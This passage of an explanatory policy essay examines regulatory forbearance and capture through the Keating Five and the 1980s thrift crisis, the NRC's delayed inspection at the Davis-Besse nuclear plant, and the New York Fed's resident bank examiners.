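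|---|---|---|
| Alan Cranston, California | Lincoln's head office | Impermissible conduct linking fundraising to official acts |
| Dennis DeConcini, Arizona | American Continental's head office | Appearance of impropriety; insensitivity and poor judgement |
| Donald Riegle, Michigan | A hotel in Detroit | Appearance of impropriety; insensitivity and poor judgement |
| John Glenn, Ohio | Keating's home state | Poor judgement |
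| John McCain, Arizona | American Continental's head office | Poor judgement |

The committee saw a pattern in which Cranston's fundraising and official activities were "substantially linked" (Los Angeles Times, *Bondholders Call for Ouster of Cranston*). Cranston had broken no law or specific Senate rule, so the committee used its power to act on "improper conduct that reflects upon the Senate", according to its statement in the Los Angeles Times (1991). In November 1991 Cranston accepted a reprimand, and in exchange the committee did not ask the full Senate to vote on censure. His speech to the Senate that day, in which he argued that other senators behaved in much the same way, angered several Republicans (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

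The committee closed the other four cases. According to the Los Angeles Times (1991), its Republicans had wanted to cite DeConcini too, but its Democrats refused, and Common Cause called the result "a cop-out". *Senate Committee Clears Glenn of Impropriety in Keating Case* (Wizda, 1991) reported that Glenn's lapse was arranging a lunch between Keating and House Speaker Jim Wright. The lunch took place in early 1988, months after Glenn had heard about the criminal referral.

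All five senators said they had done what legislators normally do for an employer in their state. They also had some reason to think the regulators in San Francisco were being unfair. Lincoln's auditor, who later took a job at Keating's company for more than $900,000 a year, had written that the examination was unusually long and hostile. Alan Greenspan, then a private consultant working for Keating's side, had vouched for Lincoln's management in 1985. The senators had no access to the examination files, so they depended on the thrift for information even more than its supervisors did.

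The defence works fairly well for a senator who asked why an examination was taking so long. It is weaker for one who proposed which rule the Board should drop, and weaker still for anything a senator did for Keating after 9 April. Under a rule the Senate adopted in 1992, senators may ask an agency about a case or urge it to reconsider, but they may not base their choice of whom to help on contributions.

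### The Speaker and the insurer's money

The Lincoln meetings concerned one thrift, but Congress also held up money that the Bank Board needed to close hundreds of others. Romer and Weingast (1991), in *Political Foundations of the Thrift Debacle*, call Congress the major source of forbearance between 1985 and 1987. In October 1985 Gray told Congress that the FSLIC needed about $15 billion. A bill to provide money was ready for a House vote in 1986 when Wright, then majority leader, took it off the calendar. Developers and bankers in Texas, Wright's home state, had complained that supervisors were restricting property loans and refusing to renegotiate bad ones. Wright let the bill proceed after Gray met him and promised that supervisors would cooperate with ailing Texas thrifts.

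The House passed the bill, but the Senate's version contained only $3 billion, and both versions died when the session ended. Thrifts were only partly to blame, because the chairman of the House banking committee would not accept a bill without money for housing, and senior senators wanted to use the bill to settle an unrelated dispute about commercial banks.

In early 1987, Wright in effect told House Democrats "no forbearance, no bill", according to a newspaper report that Romer and Weingast quote. On 1 April the House banking committee voted 25 to 24 to cut the FSLIC's new borrowing from $15 billion to $5 billion. Gray met the four senators about Lincoln the next day, when he was hardly in a position to make more enemies in Congress.

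At the end of April Wright changed sides and backed the full $15 billion, although he kept the provisions that required leniency. The Bank Board had just sued former officers of Vernon Savings, a Texas thrift for which Wright had sought lenient treatment, and the press was asking about his connections to such thrifts. The House still rejected the larger sum, 258 to 153. The final law, passed in August 1987, let the FSLIC borrow $10.8 billion, but no more than $3.75 billion in any one year. It also allowed thrifts in depressed regions to stay open with capital of 0.5 percent of assets, instead of the existing requirement of 3 percent. The GAO had recently reported that the FSLIC was already $6 billion short and might face claims of up to $50 billion.

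Congress had some reason to doubt Gray's warnings. Agencies often predict disaster when they want money, and the Board's own accounting had made the industry look healthy for years. In July 1985 Gray called a $15 billion estimate by the Board's economists a very unlikely worst case, but three months later he asked for about that amount.

### The Treasury and the budget office

The Reagan administration had pressured the Bank Board even earlier. A cabinet council led by the Treasury secretary, Donald Regan, set the administration's thrift policy and strongly opposed spending cash on closures. The Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews agency budgets for the president, urged the Board to use promissory notes and other measures that did not immediately add to the deficit. Roger Mehle, an assistant Treasury secretary, testified for a failed thrift that was suing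 the Board, though he maintained that he did so as a private citizen.

The OMB also limited the number of examiners, even though thrifts, not taxpayers, paid for them. The Board and its regional banks had 1,379 people working on examination and supervision in 1982 and 1,337 in 1984, while the industry's assets rose by more than 40 percent. When the Board asked for a much larger budget for 1985, the OMB refused. Gray got around this by transferring the examiners to the regional banks, which the thrifts owned and whose budgets the OMB did not review. By 1986 the staff had more than doubled, to 2,986.

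By 1988 neither party wanted to raise the subject. According to *Political Fortunes*, incumbents on both sides feared that a large rescue of the FSLIC would look like a bailout and cost them votes that November. The FDIC also points to Wall's efforts that year to play down the problem.

### How pressure reaches a supervisor

A senator cannot legally order a supervisor to spare a thrift, but politicians control several things a supervisor needs, most obviously its budget. An agency without enough examiners finds fewer problems, and an insurer without enough cash cannot close the thrifts it knows to be insolvent. A budget cut also looks like an ordinary effort to save public money, so the politician never has to defend a particular bank.

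Appointments take longer to work but can last for years. A president may choose someone the industry likes, as with Henkel, or wait for a strict chairman's term to end. Officials who want another term or a later post in government have a reason to avoid conflict.

Hearings and private meetings take up an agency's time and expose its leaders to criticism. Confidentiality makes this worse, because a thrift can tell a senator that its examiners are unreasonable, while the examiners may be unable to respond publicly with their findings. Transferring a case to a new team is perhaps the most direct form of pressure. The new team has to start again, and nobody has to show that the old team was wrong. Other examiners see this and may hesitate to recommend a seizure.

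Romer and Weingast argue that such interventions are rare because agencies usually give way before anyone has to intervene. An examiner who expects trouble from Congress may never write the recommendation, so a lack of interventions could mean either that politicians left the agency alone or that it had learned what they wanted. They suggest testing for this by comparing what an agency proposes with what it eventually does. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission had been proposing its new policies of the 1960s as early as the 1940s, but adopted them only after sympathetic politicians took over the White House and the relevant Senate committee. Many scholars had credited the policies to the agency's new leaders.

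By that test, political pressure does not explain the early years of forbearance, because Romer and Weingast find little evidence that the Bank Board disagreed with the policy before 1985. After that, the Board's proposals clearly differed from the results, both on funding for the FSLIC and on Lincoln.

### What the statistics show

Romer and Weingast tested their account against the House vote of May 1987 on whether to raise the FSLIC's borrowing from $5 billion to $15 billion. They estimated the probability of a yes vote from a member's party, ideology, committee seat and donations from thrift groups, and from the number of weak and strong thrifts per district in the member's state. A typical Democrat outside the banking committee had a 41 percent chance of voting yes in a state with one strong thrift per district and a 19 percent chance in a state with ten. For a typical Republican, the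 chance fell from 51 to 27 percent.

Strong thrifts opposed the larger sum because they would have paid for much of it through higher insurance charges. The effect of weak thrifts was uncertain, perhaps because their depositors wanted a better-funded insurer while their owners did not. Donations had no clear separate effect, but the data covered only the largest thrift groups and missed gifts from individual thrifts, so the role of money remains unsettled. The study also covers only one vote, whose outcome would not have changed the bill's leniency provisions. The study therefore gives good evidence that the industry's interests affected the FSLIC's funding, but it does not measure their effect on any supervisor's decision.

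Studies of elections offer more direct evidence about such decisions. In *The Politics of Bank Failures*, Brown and Dinç (2005) followed large private banks in 21 emerging markets during the 1990s. About a quarter of the banks failed within seven years. Governments were much less likely to take over a failing bank or withdraw its licence before an election than after one. The pattern held when Brown and Dinç controlled for the state of the economy and of each bank. It suggests that governments delay acting against failing banks when doing so might lose them votes, although events that affect a country's banks can also affect when it holds elections.

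Liu and Ngo (2014) avoided much of that problem by using elections for US state governors, which follow a fixed schedule. They found that a bank was about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before an election. If 20 of every 1,000 banks would normally fail in a year, about 11 would fail in the year before an election. The reduction was twice as large where the governor's party controlled both houses of the legislature, and those states accounted for the whole average effect.

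Because the elections followed a fixed schedule, governors could not have called them when banks were doing well. That leaves open who delayed the closures. Governors have some influence over state banking supervisors but none over the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. State governments may also spend more before elections, which would help borrowers repay their loans and leave fewer banks in trouble. But that would not fully explain why the effect depends so heavily on one party controlling the state. Political delay looks like the better explanation, though the study does not show that waiting made the eventual failures more expensive.

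In a 2019 study of US commercial and savings banks, Thomas Lambert found that regulators were about 45 percent less likely to take formal action against banks that lobbied. Those banks were also riskier and performed worse than others, so better management is unlikely to explain the difference. But banks that expect trouble have more reason to lobby. Lambert used statistical methods to allow for this, which work only if the factors used to predict lobbying have no other link to enforcement. Public enforcement actions also exclude the confidential findings and conversations that make up most of supervision, so a bank that lobbies might receive the same private criticism as its rivals and still avoid a public order.

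### Whether politicians should have this power

Bank supervisors can ruin a business on evidence that the public never sees, so it would be odd if elected officials could not question them. Examiners sometimes make mistakes, and a small bank may have nobody else to turn to. Congress also has to decide how much public money to risk on deposit insurance, so it was entitled to refuse Gray's request, even if that was a bad decision.

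Legislators can control supervisors openly by changing a rule for every thrift or holding a hearing on how long examinations take. They then have to defend the policy, and other firms can object. A private request about one donor's thrift avoids both. Open action can still do harm. The 1987 law, which Congress passed publicly and by large majorities, probably kept far more insolvent thrifts open than the senators' meetings did.

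The FDIC concluded from the thrift crisis that bank regulators need to remain politically independent. The United States has moved in the other direction since February 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025). The order requires independent agencies to submit significant regulations to the White House for review, allows the OMB to block the use of appropriated money for particular activities, and binds agency staff to the president's and attorney general's interpretations of the law. It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but covers its supervision of banks.

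The review of regulations does not cover most supervisory decisions, because an order to fix problems at one bank is not a regulation. Control over legal interpretation could matter more. Supervisors often act because they judge a practice to be "unsafe or unsound", and a narrower official reading of those words would weaken their authority at every bank. The OMB's power to block spending has less effect on the Federal Reserve, which does not depend on appropriations.

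President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection and competition agency, without alleging the misconduct or neglect that the law required. In June 2026 six of the nine Supreme Court justices held in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) that the president may remove such officials at will, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. Trump had dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a year before the ruling.

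The majority reasoned that officials who exercise executive power must answer to the president, who answers to voters. It added that agencies free of presidential control often become more subservient to Congress. The Bank Board's experience partly supports this, since Congress did much to weaken it after 1985. But more presidential control would probably not have made the Board stricter, because the administration also wanted to avoid closures. Accountability through elections is also weaker in supervision than elsewhere, because voters cannot punish a president for sparing a bank if they never learn that its supervisors wanted to act.

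Congress can still restrain a president in other ways, such as by requiring an agency to have a minimum number of members present, or a larger majority, before it acts. Such rules would also make it harder for the agency to act quickly against a failing firm.

The Federal Reserve is the one exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that the president can remove a Fed governor only for cause and only after giving the governor notice and a hearing. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that the majority relied on a tradition of independent monetary policy dating back to the country's first national banks.

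Bank supervision fits less easily into that tradition. According to Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026), the majority wrote that Congress may not give the Federal Reserve further regulatory powers that are only weakly connected to monetary policy. Justice Barrett, in dissent, asked whether all of its existing powers are connected closely enough and whether it may keep any that are not, but the Court did not answer. For now, the governors who oversee the largest American banks are harder to dismiss than most other regulators, but the executive order still applies to their supervisory work.

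## Davis-Besse, a reactor allowed to run past its inspection date

In early March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the cooling water. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors at the plant throughout the years the hole grew. In November 2001 it drafted an order to shut the reactor down for an inspection, but then agreed on a later date with the owner, FirstEnergy.

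The Bank Board usually knew which thrifts were insolvent, but the NRC did not know about the hole in the reactor's lid when it agreed to delay the inspection. It was weighing a different danger, cracked tubes in the same lid.

### How the acid got through the steel

Davis-Besse heats water to about 600°F under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The water and the uranium fuel sit in a steel vessel, whose lid, called the vessel head, weighs 80 tons and is 18 feet across. Tubes called nozzles pass through the head, mostly so that machinery above can move the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The head is made of carbon steel, which is strong but corrodes, and is lined with stainless steel about three-sixteenths of an inch thick.

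The cooling water contains boric acid because boron helps control the reaction. When a little water leaks out, it usually turns to steam at once and leaves harmless dry white crystals. But three nuclear engineers who advised GAO pointed out that evaporation also concentrates the acid in any remaining liquid. In a cracked nozzle, the water seeps through a gap six to eight inches long and can become highly corrosive before it reaches the surface. It can then stay wet under a crust of dry crystals. In tests, this kind of leak corroded steel at up to four inches a year.

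An NRC press release (2002) described a cavity about 4 by 5 inches and 6 inches deep. The exposed lining had bulged and begun to crack. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a burst would have let cooling water escape, and the fuel would probably have melted if the backup systems had also failed. The NRC later estimated that the reactor could have run another 2 to 13 months before the head failed, but the estimate was very uncertain. In laboratory tests on a spare head with a similar cavity, the lining burst once at 2,700 pounds per square inch and once at 2,000, below the reactor's normal pressure of 2,185.

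The alloy used for the nozzles tends to crack with age. A crack along a nozzle lets water out, while a crack around it can break the nozzle off, leaving a hole that drains the vessel. In 2001 the NRC was worried about a nozzle breaking off, but at Davis-Besse cracks along the nozzles probably caused most of the damage.

### The compromise of November 2001

In spring 2001 the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around several of its nozzles. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the owners of similar reactors, asking them to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why their reactors would be safe until they did. The inspection required a shutdown. Only two owners of the most susceptible reactors did not plan to meet the deadline. The NRC gave the owner of D.C. Cook in Michigan until mid-January because the reactor had already been off for about a month that autumn. The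 other owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until Davis-Besse shut down for refuelling on 31 March 2002.

The NRC's staff had good reason to suspect leaks. The other six reactors from the same manufacturer all had cracked, leaking nozzles, and FirstEnergy's own analyses suggested that Davis-Besse had between one and nine. The plant's licence allowed no leakage through the vessel or its nozzles, and required a shutdown within 36 hours of finding any. NRC managers thought they could not enforce this rule without a confirmed leak, but nobody could confirm one without shutting the plant down.

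The staff therefore drafted an order on the broader ground that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. The NRC had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in its 28-year history, in 1987, after it found control room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania. The draft went to the commissioners on 21 November. Officials then told FirstEnergy about the order and asked whether the company could do anything to make it unnecessary.

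FirstEnergy replied the next day. It offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor seven degrees cooler, and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle broke. One NRC official thought measures like the lower temperature were "window dressing". The staff thought the operator would reduce the risk significantly, but they wrongly assumed this person would have no other duties. FirstEnergy meant to give the task to an operator who already had regular duties.

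On 28 November Brian Sheron, the manager who led the decision, asked the staff whether they could accept the February date. Three objected. He then asked whether anyone thought the plant was unsafe to run until then, and nobody did. The NRC accepted the date. The second question shifted the burden of proof, because anyone with doubts now had to say the plant was unsafe, which only the postponed inspection could confirm.

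A lack of legal power is unlikely to be why the NRC gave way. Its lawyers had approved the draft order, and the agency later told GAO that legal weakness was not why it dropped the order. However, the director of its reactor office told the NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, that he lacked a regulatory basis for the order and so never meant to issue it. The Commission replied that no senior official remembered him saying so.

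If the NRC could have enforced the ban on leaks, its decision was forbearance, but far more limited than the Bank Board's. The NRC extended the original deadline by seven weeks, and FirstEnergy met the new one.

### What the inspectors at the plant had seen

The NRC's resident inspectors had seen signs of trouble for more than three years. Until mid-1998, the plant was losing about 0.06 gallons of cooling water a minute from sources it could not identify. The rate then rose to as much as 0.8 gallons. FirstEnergy repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the rate settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, well above the old level. The NRC did not pursue this because the rate was below its limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of the limit.

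Boric acid was also spreading through the reactor building. FirstEnergy had seldom needed to clean the air coolers there, but it cleaned them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. The radiation monitors' filters, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some held particles of rust. NRC inspection reports in 1999 described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel".

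A FirstEnergy official says that during the 2000 refuelling shutdown he showed one of the two resident inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid deposits on the vessel head. The inspector told GAO that he did not remember the report but had no reason to doubt the official. He said he would not have thought the deposits significant and would have assumed that FirstEnergy would clean the head before restarting. FirstEnergy's records indicated that it had cleaned the head, but it had left some of the acid in place to keep to its restart schedule.

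The inspectors told the regional office about conditions at the plant, but the office sent no extra staff. In a 2003 report, as GAO summarises it, the inspector general blamed poor communication within the region and between the region and headquarters. The regional branch chief responsible for inspections of the head said he had not known about the leaks. The NRC later narrowed his statement to say only that he had not known about acid on the head itself. An inspector who oversaw FirstEnergy's work on the head in 2000 did not know about the NRC's own bulletins on boric acid.

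When NRC headquarters was deciding in autumn 2001 whether Davis-Besse could keep running, it did not consult the resident inspectors, the NRC employees who saw the plant every day. Jack Strosnider, a senior manager, told GAO's advisers that people rarely expected a resident inspector to offer anything substantive on such a question. He thought the inspector was busy with other work and lacked the technical background.

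The NRC also had technical knowledge that it did not use. After French reactors developed cracks, NRC staff concluded in an internal memo of December 1994 that a leaking nozzle could corrode the head. They did not treat this as urgent, because some analyses suggested that corrosion would take at least six to nine years to threaten the head's strength. The Electric Power Research Institute, an industry research body, published corrosion tests in 1998, but an NRC official said the agency had not considered them because nobody had formally submitted the report. The institute had not submitted it because the NRC charges a fee for submissions.

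The NRC had failed to pass on a warning from Davis-Besse once before. In September 1977 a valve there stuck open, and an operator misread the situation and interfered with the emergency cooling water. A supervisor noticed the mistake after 20 minutes, and the reactor, which was running at low power, suffered no damage. The NRC investigated but did not alert other plants. In March 1979 operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania made the same mistake with a reactor at full power, and much of its core melted.

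### How a good record reduced scrutiny

The NRC consistently rated FirstEnergy a good performer while the hole was growing. Regional officials paid much less attention to plants with that reputation when they met to review each plant's performance. Between February 1997 and March 2000, the region mentioned leaking cooling water only once in its assessments of Davis-Besse and never mentioned the other signs. The region was also short of staff and sent those it had to plants with known problems. The job of senior project engineer for Davis-Besse was vacant for most of the 12 months from June 1997 and again from September 1999 to May 2000, which reduced inspection hours.

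In April 2000 the NRC adopted a new inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, which concentrates on the equipment that matters most for safety. Inspectors could now report only problems of more than minor significance, so they stopped reporting the leaks. Davis-Besse received the best rating, green, on everything until the discovery in 2002. The NRC also dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes because inspectors had rarely had time to use it.

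An agency with too few inspectors reasonably sends them where it expects trouble. But when a good rating leads to fewer inspections, inspectors find fewer problems, which then supports the good rating. In 1999 the NRC cited FirstEnergy after boric acid corroded several bolts on a valve. It checked some of the repairs the company promised and assumed the rest would work.

### What the risk estimate left out

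To help decide on the date, the NRC estimated how much the cracked nozzles added to the risk of core damage, meaning serious damage to the fuel. It put the frequency of a nozzle breaking off at 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years. It used FirstEnergy's figure of 0.0027 for the chance that a break would lead to core damage. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of 54 in a million per year, enough to roughly double the plant's existing risk of core damage.

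Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, which the NRC was using, the agency generally allows such increases when they are below 1 in a million per year. It wants more analysis for increases between 1 and 10 in a million, and generally refuses larger ones. The estimate of 54 in a million is more than five times the upper limit.

The NRC told GAO that this comparison was wrong because the plant would run for only seven weeks, or 0.13 of a year. Averaged over the whole year, the increase would be 7 in a million, which the staff had rounded down to 5, and would fall in the middle band. GAO's advisers called this reading "at best unusual", and GAO found no evidence that the NRC had used it before February 2004.

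The NRC is right that seven weeks carry less risk than a year. But averaging risk over a year would allow almost any danger that was short enough. For example, a fault that added 100 in a million per year would pass if it lasted a month, because the annual average would be about 8. Even on the NRC's reading, the guide called for further analysis.

The 0.02 figure was poorly supported. FirstEnergy had estimated 0.00258. The NRC gave the company no credit for an earlier inspection and arrived at 0.034, which a staff member then lowered to 0.02 to "reflect best estimate". About a dozen people involved in the case could not agree on where the number came from. FirstEnergy's calculation had also left out the four nozzles at the centre of the head because the company considered them unlikely to crack, but the inspection later found cracks right through three central nozzles.

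The staff did not calculate how far off the estimate might be. The NRC later said it believed its results were accurate to within a factor of two or three, but gave no basis for this. If the risk were three times the estimate, even the averaged figure would rise from 5 to 15 in a million and exceed the upper limit.

The staff's most serious omission was corrosion from acid that leaked through cracks running along the nozzles. They considered only cracks running around the nozzles. GAO's advisers concluded that a proper analysis would have shown a clear need for a prompt shutdown. An NRC official said in Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002) that the agency would have closed the plant immediately if it had known about the hole. The NRC considers it unfair to judge the decision by what the inspection found later. That objection is reasonable for the hole itself, but the 1994 memo and the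 published tests gave the staff reason to consider corrosion.

The estimate may not have decided the matter. Sheron told the advisers that he used it only as a "calibration point" and would have given it little weight unless it was extreme. Other officials said they had relied on it, and one ignored it. The guide had no instructions on how much weight to give the estimate.

### Borrowed guidance and missing reasons

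The NRC had no specific guidance on when to shut a plant down, so it used Regulatory Guide 1.174, which covers requests to change a plant's licence. Under the guide's five principles, the plant must meet the regulations, keep several independent layers of protection, keep adequate safety margins, add little to the risk of core damage, and monitor the effects of the change. The guide does not explain what to do if a plant meets only some of them.

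In mid-September 2001 the NRC staff concluded that Davis-Besse met only the first principle. GAO reports that they later decided it probably didn't meet that one either, which the NRC disputes. Yet by the end of November they had accepted the delay. GAO found no record of the 28 November meeting or of how the staff's view of the principles had changed, although NRC guidance requires staff to document important meetings and the reasons for decisions.

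The NRC sent FirstEnergy its written reasons in December 2002, a year late and after NRC reviewers had noticed they were missing. The agency now found that the plant had met four of the principles, and that the fifth, on monitoring, did not matter for such a short period. Reasons written after the event are weak evidence of what people thought at the time. GAO said it could not tell whether the decision was reasonable, though it did not necessarily disagree with the decision.

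### Whether the owner's costs decided the matter

In December 2002 the inspector general reported that a desire to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown had driven the decision "in large part". FirstEnergy had told the NRC that an earlier shutdown could be expensive and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*. Several NRC staff members told GAO's advisers that the industry, Congress and the commissioners wanted plants to keep running, but the advisers could not establish how much this mattered.

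The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, answered for the whole Commission in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel* (2003). He called the finding incorrect and argued that the staff considered cost only after unanimously agreeing there was no significant safety concern. The bulletin had allowed owners to justify a later date, and the inspection found cracks of the size and type the staff had predicted. He accepted only that the staff should have written down their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's safety measures.

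Meserve is right about the cracks, and the cracks are the best evidence that the staff's judgement was defensible. The unanimity is weaker evidence, because three people had objected before Sheron changed the question. GAO found nothing in the NRC's files to support or refute the inspector general's finding. A written record from November 2001 might have settled the dispute, possibly in the NRC's favour.

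Even if the inspector general was right, that would not prove capture. One of the NRC's official goals at the time was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated, and the inspector general acknowledged that the delay was consistent with that goal. Concern for FirstEnergy's costs may have reflected this general policy rather than a favour to one company. The inspector general's five findings do not cover whether the industry had secured the policy.

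### Relying on the owner for the facts

The NRC objected that GAO had understated how heavily the agency must rely on owners for information. Federal rules require owners to give it complete and accurate information, and a few inspectors cannot check everything at a plant that produces several thousand problem reports a year. The NRC's own review found that FirstEnergy's answers to the 2001 bulletin did not match what investigators discovered later. The NRC thought it might have found the damage a few months sooner if the answers had been accurate.

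GAO replied that NRC staff already had some of the missing information and could have asked for the rest. The staff had questioned FirstEnergy's answers but had not independently checked the results of its past inspections of the head. FirstEnergy's answers help explain the decision in November 2001, but not why the NRC failed to follow up the signs its own inspectors had seen since 1998.

FirstEnergy later paid a fine of more than $5 million to the NRC, the largest in the agency's history, and $28 million under a settlement with the Justice Department, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident*. In the 2006 settlement, the company accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the NRC to keep the plant running past December 2001.

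The shutdown itself cost far more. Davis-Besse stayed closed until March 2004, and FirstEnergy spent about $640 million on repairs, preparations and replacement electricity, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling shutdown. For more than a decade, mainly to save money, the company had put off changes that would have made the reactor head easier to inspect.

### Safeguards for resident inspectors

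The NRC has several rules to stop resident inspectors from growing too close to a plant. They normally spend no more than seven years at one site, and they may not own shares in the companies they inspect. Most sites have two resident inspectors, and specialists from the regional office carry out some inspections. Bank supervisors also rotate their examiners.

None of these rules addresses the main problem at Davis-Besse, which was that the inspectors did not understand what the signs of the leaks meant and had little time to investigate. GAO does not suggest that they ignored the leaks out of loyalty to FirstEnergy. Rotation can even make a slow change harder to notice. An inspector who arrived in 2000 would have found workers cleaning the air coolers about once a month and might have assumed this was normal.

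The NRC's later changes dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. The agency trained inspectors to recognise boric acid corrosion, told them to review all of a plant's problem reports and look back five years for recurring faults, and encouraged regional managers to visit each reactor at least once every two years. It also required more thorough inspections of vessel heads, and many plants replaced theirs.

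The NRC was slower to examine safety culture, meaning whether a company puts safety ahead of production. In 2004, GAO recommended that the NRC monitor safety culture at every plant. The NRC objected that such judgements were subjective and would draw it into managing the plants. It has since changed its reviews to recognise sooner when an owner stops putting safety first.

### The NRC since May 2025

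On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to speed up licensing and balance safety against the benefits of nuclear technology. The order requires staff cuts, although it allows some functions to grow, including the licensing of new reactors. It also requires the agency to revise its inspection system, the Reactor Oversight Process, to reduce unnecessary burdens. In July 2025 the NRC published its own proposals for improving inspections.

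The order's most detailed requirements concern licensing. *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025), by the NRC's Office of the Inspector General, explains that the agency must set fixed deadlines for decisions and enforce them with caps on its hourly fees. The NRC must recover most of its budget through fees, so a review that runs past its deadline could leave it short of money. The order gave the agency 18 months, until late November 2026, to issue final rules. The NRC must also now send its rules to the White House for review under the earlier order on independent agencies.

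The deadlines do not apply to a decision like the one in November 2001, because it was not a licensing request. But inspectors may have less time to follow up small signs of trouble if the NRC loses staff while its work increases. The owners of three closed plants, including the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, are seeking to restart them, and the NRC has to inspect their new and restored equipment.

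The order also reduces the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, to the minimum needed for its legal duties. GAO's advisers thought the staff should have consulted the committee about the nozzles before agreeing to the delay. At its first full meeting after the discovery, the committee repeatedly criticised the staff for not calculating the uncertainty in their risk estimate. A smaller committee would probably have less time for problems the law does not require it to review.

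## Examiners stationed inside large banks

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had two resident inspectors at Davis-Besse, while the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed) assigns a dozen or more people to each of the largest banks it supervises. For years, these teams worked in offices inside the banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises banks with national charters, also keeps resident examiners at the largest ones. A large banking group can have both teams, because the Federal Reserve supervises the parent company and the OCC supervises the bank that company owns.

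### What the teams do

In *Supervising Large, Complex Financial Institutions* (2015), Eisenbach, Haughwout and four colleagues used staff interviews and internal data to describe the New York Fed's supervisory teams. All six worked at the New York Fed, and they did not assess how well the teams performed.

A senior officer leads each team and deals with the bank's chief executive and board. Financial analysts follow earnings and capital, while other members study the bank's main businesses or its governance. Risk specialists cover dangers such as bad loans and trading losses, and report to both the team's leader and their own department. In 2014, the teams at the most important firms averaged 13 members of their own, plus about nine risk specialists.

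Most of the examiners' work is continuous monitoring. They meet managers, sometimes without an agenda, and read the reports that the bank prepares for its own executives. They often ask several people the same question, since conflicting answers can point to a problem. They cannot study every report in detail, so they mostly look for changes since the last one. As a result, they are likely to miss a weakness that has been there all along.

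If something looks wrong, the team can open a formal examination, which involves a notice to the bank, a memo defining the scope, written findings and a closing meeting. Managers review every stage. Teams often prefer a less formal investigation because it is quicker. Either route can lead to a supervisory finding or a more severe action, and the most serious decisions go to a committee of officials from across the Federal Reserve System.

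Between January 2011 and November 2014, the New York Fed issued about 1,500 supervisory findings to the 12 most important firms it supervised. It took only about 20 formal actions, such as cease and desist orders, which the Federal Reserve usually makes public. By the end of that period, about 710 of the findings were still open, or roughly 60 per firm, and their average age was more than a year and a half. The backlog does not prove that supervisors were lax, because some repairs to a bank's systems take that long, but a bank with 60 open findings may not treat any one of them as urgent.

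### The Beim report

In spring 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim to work out what its supervisors should learn from the financial crisis. Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former investment banker, spent the summer on the review with eight senior New York Fed officials and interviewed dozens of employees. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Dudley promised to keep the results secret, which Beim thought made the team bolder. The report became public in 2011 only because a commission investigating the crisis had obtained it and posted it online.

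Beim found that supervisors had shown "excessive deference to banks" and so were less forceful in looking for problems and following up on them. They also deferred to their own bosses, and many were afraid to speak up. Managers wanted consensus, so each finding went through several rounds of review that tended to soften it. Before the crisis, staff had given long presentations on the risks building in the financial system, but the meetings ended without anyone proposing what to do. One supervisor told Beim, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Senior officials asked Beim to delete the remark, and he refused.

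Beim himself used the word "capture" more carefully. In *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014), he told a Senate subcommittee that he had found no evidence of the New York Fed putting banks' interests ahead of the public's, but had found a great deal of what he called the "weak form" of capture, in which a regulator does not strictly enforce the rules. This definition does not specify a cause, so it includes much that Carpenter and Moss would not count as capture.

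Beim thought examiners kept quiet partly because agreeing with colleagues helped them get promoted. He also believed that most able regulators hoped for a better-paid job at a bank, although he had no data on this. Another reason, he thought, was that examiners need bankers to explain what a bank's documents mean. A bank has to hand over the documents, but in his view a confrontational examiner gets only the facts, without help understanding them. He drew this from his time running investment banking at Bankers Trust. Around 1980, a team from the New York Fed asked him to explain swaps, then a new kind of derivative. After several hours with him, they still understood swaps far less well than his own staff did.

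The report relied on what people remembered after a disaster, when it was easy to see what they should have done. It also attributed to only "a number of people" the view that supervisors were too deferential. But the officials who worked on it were criticising their own institution and expected no publicity, so they had little reason to exaggerate.

### Carmen Segarra at Goldman Sachs

Beim advised the New York Fed to hire independent-minded experts, even if some turned out to have "disruptive personalities". On 31 October 2011 it hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer who had spent more than 13 years helping banks comply with regulations, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. One of her tasks was to assess whether Goldman had an adequate firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her manager, Johnathon Kim, told her to judge the policy against SR 08-08, a Federal Reserve guidance letter on compliance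 at large banks.

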